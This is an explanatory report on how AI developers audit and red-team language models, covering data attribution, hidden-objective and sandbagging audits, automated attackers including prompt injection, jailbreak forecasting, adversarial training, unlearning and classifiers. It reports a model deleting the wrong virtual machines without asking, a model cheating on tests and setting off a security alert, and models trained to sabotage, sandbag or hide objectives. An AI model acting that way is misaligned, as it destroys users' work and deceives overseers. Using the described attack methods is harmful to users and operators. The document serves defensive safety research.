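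Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well influence scores work when the right answer is known. They removed all the sentences they could find with a particular grammatical feature from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest. When only the first model learned the feature, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. They did the same with facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland.

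The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the feature. The best figure was 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", and for facts it was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Some of the apparent misses were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn when to write "himself". But an ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly. It matched the best influence method on one other grammatical feature and did worse on the remaining tests, although its poor score on facts came partly from how the researchers set up the comparison.

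A more basic reason the facts were hard to trace is that models seem to learn much of what they know from scattered hints, so there may be no short list of examples to find. When the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, the models' accuracy on the facts fell by less than four percentage points. These models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and influence scores may behave differently in larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

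### Retraining to check the explanation

A high score is therefore best treated as a lead, which the developer can test by changing the suspect examples and retraining the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2, a language model whose developer had published its post-training data and intermediate versions.

The researchers studied a stage of post-training that uses 378,341 pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused plainly worded harmful requests, but it complied with about 7.6% of similar requests in a slightly different, harmless-looking form. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and standard safety tests missed it because they used the plain form.

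To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the activations that a harmful reply and a refusal produced in the earlier version of the model, and took the difference as the direction of the unwanted change. They calculated a similar direction for each training pair, from the rejected reply to the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first one. In many pairs near the top, the preferred reply went along with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused it. The developer had used another language model to grade the replies, and that model had apparently graded these pairs the wrong way round.

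Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful replies from 7.6% to 2.9%. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut them only to 6.7%, which is good evidence that the method had found a real cause. Ranking the whole set cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for having a language model rate how toxic each reply was.

But the toxicity ratings worked nearly as well, cutting harmful replies to 3.6%, and both of the other methods did better than the new one when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. The new method's larger advantage may be that developers don't need to know what they are looking for. Xiao and Aranguri first noticed the behaviour after grouping a random sample of prompts and training pairs by similarity. In one group the model was learning to put titles in bold, in another it was learning to give longer answers to greetings,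 and a third contained harmful requests that it had started to answer. A person still had to read the groups to see which one mattered. The retraining experiments covered only one behaviour in one family of models.

Attribution results also depend on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supported their claim about the data. A company might do this if a rights holder asked whether a book had influenced its model.

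Attackers can also use influence estimates to poison training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) discusses an attack that used these estimates to choose which training examples to alter, although the attack reliably changed behaviour only in image models.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Leak checks and attribution start with a suspicious reply or a known behaviour. In an audit, the investigators may have neither, and have to find out what, if anything, is wrong with the model.

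Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether people could do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during reinforcement learning, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

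Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways that made it reveal what it had learned to hide, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret.

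This result supports giving auditors the data, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The three winning teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights.

The training data may also have been unusually helpful because the objective was planted. The model had learned about the flaws from documents that described them, so a team that searched for the right subject could read a description of the behaviour it was looking for. The OLMo 2 fault came from a set of badly graded replies rather than from documents describing it, and an investigator could have read many of those replies without seeing the pattern.

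### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can repeat an audit with different tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that tried the same puzzle using conversation, training-data search and interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often got stuck on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

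Anthropic reported that the interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. This is better evidence for the value of data than the human game, because it comes from many attempts. But it concerns the same model and the same objective, and the researchers had used that puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often in other cases.

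Later work weakened the case that data is essential. An article in Anthropic's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that agents with a newer interpretability tool could find the cause of the same model's behaviour without seeing the data that produced it. For this model, better access to the network's internals could make up for missing data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. An automated investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the model being tested to continue, raised this to 58%. None of the tools for examining the model's internals did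 as well.

AuditBench's investigator had no tool for searching training data, so the benchmark doesn't measure that data's value, but it does show that an audit's success depends on how the model acquired its fault. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. Marks and colleagues also used documents, so their game may have been easier than auditing a model that acquired its fault another way.

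In some runs, the investigator agent also kept asking general questions after a tool's output had pointed almost directly to the hidden behaviour. An auditor given the training data might similarly overlook useful evidence, since a search of billions of documents will turn up many suspicious passages unrelated to the fault.

### Audits without the training data

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI and other organisations set a harder problem. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to appear less capable. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It trained the three honest ones to behave oddly in harmless ways, such as overusing double negatives. The investigating team had the models themselves but did not know how the first team had trained them.

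After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. A single correct worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, and they caught the one they had missed. But training sometimes improved honest models too, and the investigators ended with only two of the five classified correctly.

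This failure cannot fairly be compared with the success of the three teams that had training data, because the two games differed in too many other ways. The AISI game had decoys, which Marks and colleagues did not use, and an opposing team that was trying to win. Taylor and colleagues also pointed out that one investigating team and ten models, including those from a practice round, were too few to estimate how often any method would work.

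An audit can succeed without a model's training data when the model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who normally reviews the results of Anthropic's audits reviewed these and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

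The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found these examples by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This matters in practice because companies already rely on such agents. Anthropic used them when preparing its published safety reports on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

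Another possible substitute for the training data is to fine-tune a small number of the model's parameters on a fixed set of examples and watch for unexpected behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this exposed hidden behaviours in controlled tests, even when the researchers didn't know what triggered them. The researchers had not yet compared the method with other auditing methods. It also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which an outside evaluator may lack along with the training data.

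### Who gets to see the data

A developer's own staff are best placed to use its training data, and outsiders can rarely repeat their work. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they needed the post-training data and intermediate versions of the model to retrain it. They wrote that the OLMo family was the only recent, competitive open-source one to publish both. Other developers publish their models' weights but not the data, so an outside researcher can have full white-box access to a model and still be unable to trace any behaviour to its source in the training data.

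Developers have commercial and copyright reasons to keep training data secret. The data can also contain personal information, which would be more likely to leak if every evaluator had a copy.

A company could avoid some of these problems by running searches on an evaluator's behalf. For a leak check, the evaluator would send a list of suspicious phone numbers and learn only which ones appeared in the corpus, and how often. Tracing a behaviour this way is harder, because the evaluator often has to read the documents to judge whether they explain it. The evaluator would also have to trust the company to search all the data and report embarrassing results. For influence estimates, the evaluator would need to know which methods the company had tried, since a different method might have identified different examples.

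## Attacking one's own model before outsiders can

A developer can trace and repair a failure only after somebody finds it, which is the red team's job before release. The team decides which harms to look for, generates attacks, scores the model's replies, groups the failures by type and passes them on for repair. A mistake at any of these steps can make the model look safer than it is.

### From a list of harms to a list of failures

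What counts as a failure in testing depends on which harms the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-5.6, a family of three models it released in July 2026. For cyberattacks, OpenAI concentrated on intrusions into industrial control systems, self-spreading attacks on widely used software, and multi-billion-dollar intrusions into international banking. It reasoned that an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of replies to carry out such an attack, and that finding a new jailbreak for each one would be slow and costly. Its red teams therefore looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

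People can write attacks by hand, but they can't read half a million replies, so a classifier or another language model usually scores them. If it wrongly flags harmless replies, staff waste time reading them, and if it misses harmful ones, the failures stay in the model undetected. Perez and colleagues advised setting the classifier to flag more replies than necessary, then having people or other classifiers check the flagged ones.

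The scorer also has to reject failures that couldn't happen in practice. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker at OpenAI and gave it no credit for changing things a real attacker couldn't reach. They also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the model to translate it. A reply can break the rules and still be useless, for example if the jailbreak has confused the model, so OpenAI measured how many cybersecurity tasks GPT-5.6 could still complete while jailbroken.

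Grouping reduces thousands of bad replies to a list of faults short enough for engineers to work through. They need the text of each attack and its success rate. If an attack succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, ten safe replies after the repair are almost no evidence that the repair worked.

### Machine-written questions in 2022

Perez and colleagues automated most of this procedure for their Gopher chatbot. They gave the underlying Gopher model the opening line of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. This produced the 500,000 questions that they also used to look for leaked training data. A classifier built on a much smaller version of Gopher then classified each of the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

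It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, so people who weren't trying to provoke the chatbot could have seen the same behaviour.

The researchers sorted the questions that had caused offensive replies into 100 groups, based on the words in each question. Questions in one group asked what the chatbot would do if there were no rules or consequences, and it readily described doing something unethical. Questions in another group, about embarrassing moments, drew vulgar answers. Based on these groups, one possible fix was to give the chatbot more examples of a speaker rejecting the premise of a question.

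Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to try to make the questions more effective, rewarding the question-writing model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The most aggressive version got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had favored questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. This version had found little more than one fault, so a developer that looked only at the success rate would have overrated it as a red team.

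A milder version, which the researchers penalised more heavily for drifting from the original model, wrote questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human attackers in an earlier dataset. The people and the machine also found different things, and 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies did not appear anywhere in the human dataset. The human attackers' questions were themselves offensive in 36% of cases, compared with at most 19% for the automated methods.

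Testing with single questions also missed some failures. When one model spent up to 16 turns trying to provoke a chatbot, the chatbot tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on, and each offensive reply made another more likely.

### Training an attacker against a defender

An attacker that trains against a fixed model can keep repeating whatever works. Newer methods train the defender as well, so that old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

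In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind at Microsoft. The attacker received a forbidden goal and had up to five turns to message the defender, and it could use each reply in its next attempt. Another language model scored how far each reply met the goal. The researchers trained the attacker alone before training the two models in alternation, because an untrained attacker fails so often that neither model learns much. They also rewarded the defender for answering harmless requests, since it could otherwise have succeeded by refusing everything.

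Their best attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 90% and 91% of the goals in two standard test sets when it attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without attack training, the same model succeeded on about 60% when given the same instructions. The trained attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three models it had not attacked in training, which is strong evidence of transfer between language models. But GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, the other three models were small, and none of them had the extra classifiers that companies now add to their leading models.

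Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried models that had lost their refusals but had not been trained as attackers. The best of these reached only 55%, so a model that will say anything is not necessarily good at persuading another model to do the same.

Their trained attackers settled on a narrow range of approaches, much as the 2022 model had with invisibility, and two techniques meant to preserve variety did not solve the problem. The narrow range probably left gaps in what the defender learned to resist. After training, the success rate of attacks from one standard set fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, but a collection of jailbreaks in a different style still succeeded 24% of the time, down from 39.3%.

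### An attacker trained on the scale of a commercial model

OpenAI's GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, an attack that gives a model instructions that conflict with the ones it should follow. The attacker often hides these instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. For example, if someone asks an AI agent to summarise their inbox, an email there might get the agent to send their private files to a stranger.

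Wallace and colleagues also found that training against a single defender led to a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an earlier run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses. The full training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The researchers said this made it the largest safety training run published by then.

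The researchers compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, in which human attackers had tried to hijack AI agents. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as the human competitors when it could write only one attack without trying it out. It did better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did best. On ten other data-theft tasks, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

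GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, to order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues cautioned that these results do not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it would miss. The competition scenarios set the attack's goal and location in advance, so they tested only part of a human red teamer's work.

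OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts then succeeded against that model in the competition scenarios. This is an improvement on earlier models, but GPT-5.6 was tested against the same attacker it had been trained to resist. The researchers also replayed the human competitors' attacks, and none worked. Those attacks are a more independent test because they came from outside GPT-Red, but their writers had aimed them at older models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6.

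### What access to the model's internals adds

Using gradients to search for prompts that cause failures often produces nonsense strings that no ordinary user would type. Wallace and colleagues added that such searches can take a very large number of queries and that the prompts they find often don't work on other models. They treated gradient-based searches as a complement to attacks written by language models.

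Seeing the probabilities behind a reply is often more useful than seeing the reply alone. Suppose a model refuses two prompts, but would have complied with one once in 100 attempts and with the other once in a billion. A customer sees only two refusals, while the developer can see which prompt is worth developing further. GPT-Red often received such probabilities during training. This is grey-box access by the usual definition, so a company could give outside testers the same information without handing over the weights.

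Developers can also attack a model with a version of it that they trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This version will write dangerous test questions that the public version would refuse to write. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest, however, that it still needs training to become a strong attacker.

A developer can switch safeguards off to see which one stopped an attack. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak its automated search found for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%. The jailbreak had therefore left the model's abilities intact, and the safeguards around the model were preventing most of the harm. A customer using the same jailbreak would have seen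 only that it usually failed.

### What the tests of GPT-5.6 cost and found

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about a month. After finding the jailbreak that let the model complete 10% of the CyberGym tasks, the company strengthened its safeguards, and the success rate for that particular attack fell to zero. OpenAI thought some universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model, and aimed to make them slow and difficult to find.

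Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. They used human experts and automated methods, and most had already tested earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reported that before launch it had dealt with everything they found.

AISI tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes between them. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI did not publish the time or success rate for each round, so outsiders cannot tell whether later rounds were harder than earlier ones.

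It isn't quite fair to compare AISI's staff with a huge automated search, even though they seemed to find in hours what it had failed to find. OpenAI published no CyberGym scores for AISI's jailbreaks, and AISI's testers had information that real attackers don't. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block a reply, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

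Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards, and the attacker has 20 options for each, only one of which works. A tester who can see which safeguard blocked the request can find the working options one at a time, in at most 60 attempts. A customer who sees only that the request failed may have to try as many as 8,000 combinations, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps making suspicious requests. Real safeguards don't separate this neatly, and attackers can pick up hints from the replies, but the difference in effort could still be large.

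AISI's success shows that the jailbreaks exist, but not that an ordinary user would succeed or how long a determined criminal would need. Once someone has found a jailbreak, other people may be able to use it without the information that helped to find it. This is a good reason to give testers more help than attackers will have, as long as nobody treats the time testers took as an estimate of the time attackers would need.

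### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose, with invented figures, that a red team sends 100,000 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The red team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

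A limit of three failures in 100,000 requests would still allow 30,000 failures in a billion similar requests. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion, the red team would need to run 3 billion tests without a failure.

The limit rises further if the scorer misses some failures. If it recognises only 80% of harmful replies, the same clean result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4 in 100,000.

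The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, but attackers look for requests that make the model fail. If they sent only a million of the billion requests, using an approach that works once in ten attempts, they would cause 100,000 failures, more than three times the calculated maximum. The test result would still hold for the kind of requests it contained.

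### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

A red team can learn more from the same number of prompts by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) called this the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow predictably as the set gets larger.

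To find the pattern, they converted each probability *p* into a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous prompts, the score has an approximately straight-line relationship with rarity:

log(1/*n*) = *as* + *b*,

where *s* is the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers estimated the constants from the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended the line to larger values of *n*. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes.

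The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log *p* by the same factor. The table uses invented figures in which each tenfold increase halves −log *p*.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one works | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

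A red team that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, someone who tries 100,000 prompts will probably find one that works one time in ten.

Many prompts that rarely work can also add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the single worst prompt.

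The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts, so the researchers could forecast from a small part of the set and compare the forecast with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

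Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were that close. The average error was much larger, about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been enormous. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation when the researcher can see the model's probabilities. But a model could give the same instructions in many different words, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 complete replies to each prompt. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

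The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between buying many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, only a little better than the 54% from always picking the more common answer. When the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

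These estimates depend on the test prompts resembling the ones people send after release. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular service may receive billions. Their method improves on the zero-failures calculation when requests stay similar to the test prompts, but it shares that calculation's weakness when attackers change their requests.

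### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI made its test requests more realistic by reusing real ones. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allowed this use of their data, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated system labelled the new replies, and OpenAI used the labels to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

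To check the method, the company also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with what the model had actually done. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work it had not done.

These errors are far smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, but OpenAI had an easier task. It estimated how often fairly common failures occur, while Jones and colleagues predicted the worst prompt in a much larger set. OpenAI's check showed only that the replay was realistic. The company could not fairly compare its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed its method since then. Any attackers in the old conversations were also attacking GPT-5.5, not looking for weaknesses in the new safeguards.

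### Harms nobody thought to test

A forecast can cover only failures that someone has already defined. Perez and colleagues tried to get beyond their own assumptions by having a language model list 10,000 groups of people and write questions about them. Their chatbot was more offensive about white men and other majority groups than about many minorities, which they attributed to the instructions they had written to make it respectful. Some of the suggested groups were useless, such as gnomes and people who like brunch. The method could also reveal only unexpected targets of offensive language, not unexpected kinds of harm.

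Developers can catch more problems if they define failure more broadly. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. One user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, shutting down running programs and possibly destroying unsaved work. A red team looking only for jailbreaks would have missed this, since nobody was attacking the model.

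Testers sometimes find a problem while measuring something else. AISI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks when it noticed that the model tried to cheat in 12% of its attempts. During one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

OpenAI also searched GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to the replayed ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. But new kinds of failure are most likely to appear in the new kinds of work people give a more capable model. The old conversations contain little of that work, because people had little reason to ask an older model to do things it couldn't do.

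## Choosing and making a fix

A red team hands over a list of failures, with example attacks and success rates, and the developer has to decide what to do about each one. It can train the model to resist the attacks, try to remove the knowledge behind the harmful replies, put a classifier around the model, take away a tool or feature, or hold back the release. The choice depends partly on the failure. Any of the five might stop a model from giving advice on weapons, but a classifier that looks for forbidden subjects won't catch a model that deletes the wrong files while working for an honest user.

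Developers also have to decide which failures deserve the most work. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious when no other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

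### Training the model on successful attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that succeeded against it, paired with the replies it should have given. The developer attacks the current model, adds the results to a collection, and trains the model on a mixture of attacks and ordinary examples, which help keep it from treating every request as an attack. The developer then repeats the process on the new version, because the old attacks are no longer a good guide to the model's weaknesses.

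Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how resistance to attack changes as models grow and as attackers and defenders use more computing power. They mostly used models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because it is easy to tell whether an attack on such a model has worked. The attacks added a short string to the text to change the model's answer. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers made 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some not. The models they trained this way had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

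On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally resistant, but they used more computing power overall because each round required much more. Without adversarial training, larger models were not always harder to attack; on the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another with about a fiftieth as many parameters.

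Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding in 2% of attempts as the developer spends more on adversarial training. The trend was roughly

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*,

where *D* is the computing power spent on defence, *A* is what the attacker needs, and *k* and *s* are constants for each model. In every model they studied, *s* was below 1. If *s* were 0.5, to take an invented figure, a developer that quadrupled its spending would only force the attacker to double theirs. When both sides double their spending, therefore, the attacker succeeds more often.

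The trend was better for the developer in larger models, where the same amount of computing power used for defence forced the attacker to use more. Howe and colleagues thought that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to do the work. The developer does adversarial training once per model, while the attackers in this study had to work out a new string for each text. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, however, can reuse it.

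*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to attack chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its results agree with the earlier finding that size alone does not consistently make models harder to break.

Adversarial training can also produce a fix that covers little more than the reported attack. Howe and colleagues trained their models against strings placed at the end of a text. The models got better at resisting a weaker attack in the same position, and the larger ones resisted most attacks that put the string slightly earlier. But no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Bullwinkel and colleagues' chat model had a similar gap for jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style. A developer can look for such gaps by leaving some kinds of attack out of the training set and testing the repaired model on them.

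Training has also made commercial models more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tests itself. It credited the improvement to new training techniques, which may or may not have been adversarial training in the strict sense. The model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the company also kept its classifiers.

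A model repaired this way costs no more to run than before, but the developer must first pay to find enough attacks and retrain the model. The developer also has to repeat its other tests, because changing the weights to fix one behaviour may alter others.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses something it has learned. In the simplest version, the developer collects one set of text that the model should forget and another that it should still handle well. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

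*L*(keep) − *λL*(forget),

where *L* is the loss, as in the formula for influence, and *λ* determines how hard the training pushes towards forgetting. The model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while its predictions for the rest stay as good as possible.

The main attraction of unlearning is that it takes far less computing power than filtering the data and training a new model. This helps when a developer discovers only after pre-training that a model knows too much about a dangerous subject. Unlike a classifier, the change also stays with the weights when somebody downloads them.

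The difficulty is choosing *λ*. If it is too low, the knowledge remains recoverable, and if it is too high, useful abilities degrade. Chen and colleagues described both faults in existing methods. Even a model that stops answering questions about the subject may recover the knowledge after a little fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking, which has a similar aim.

To check whether unlearning has worked, a developer should briefly fine-tune a copy of the model and see whether the knowledge comes back. This test matters most for open-weights models and for companies that let customers fine-tune. On an ordinary hosted service, outsiders can't change the weights, and the developer can also use a classifier, which is easier than unlearning to adjust or to remove if it causes trouble. For a leaked phone number, a program that blocks that exact number in replies is simpler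 than either.

### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to block jailbreaks used to get help with weapons. The method begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

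A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developer expands this collection by translating and rewording the examples and by adding known jailbreaks and new machine-written ones. It then trains two classifiers on these examples and a large pool of harmless text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop the reply partway through. When the developer learns of a new danger, it can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

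Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier-protected system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated combined 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports answered all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report looked successful at first, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

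The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues reduced the refusals by writing more rules about what was harmless and adjusting the thresholds, and they used a smaller model for the classifiers to save computing power. They then tested the new version on automated attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, including kinds of attack absent from its training data. It blocked 95% of them, while the model alone refused 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

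These good results come from different systems. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused almost half of its users, and the one with few refusals was tested only against automated attacks. The low refusal rate also depended on a narrow set of rules. With the broader rules used in the human test, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bug bounty. The 2025 paper reported none, so this may refer to a later round of testing.

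A classifier that sometimes fails can still make a long project much harder. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues took this as a 60% chance of getting what an attacker needs at each step of a complex process. The chance of succeeding at all of ten steps would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They presented this model as an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult, and an attacker who kept trying at each step would do better.

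### Checking the request and the reply together

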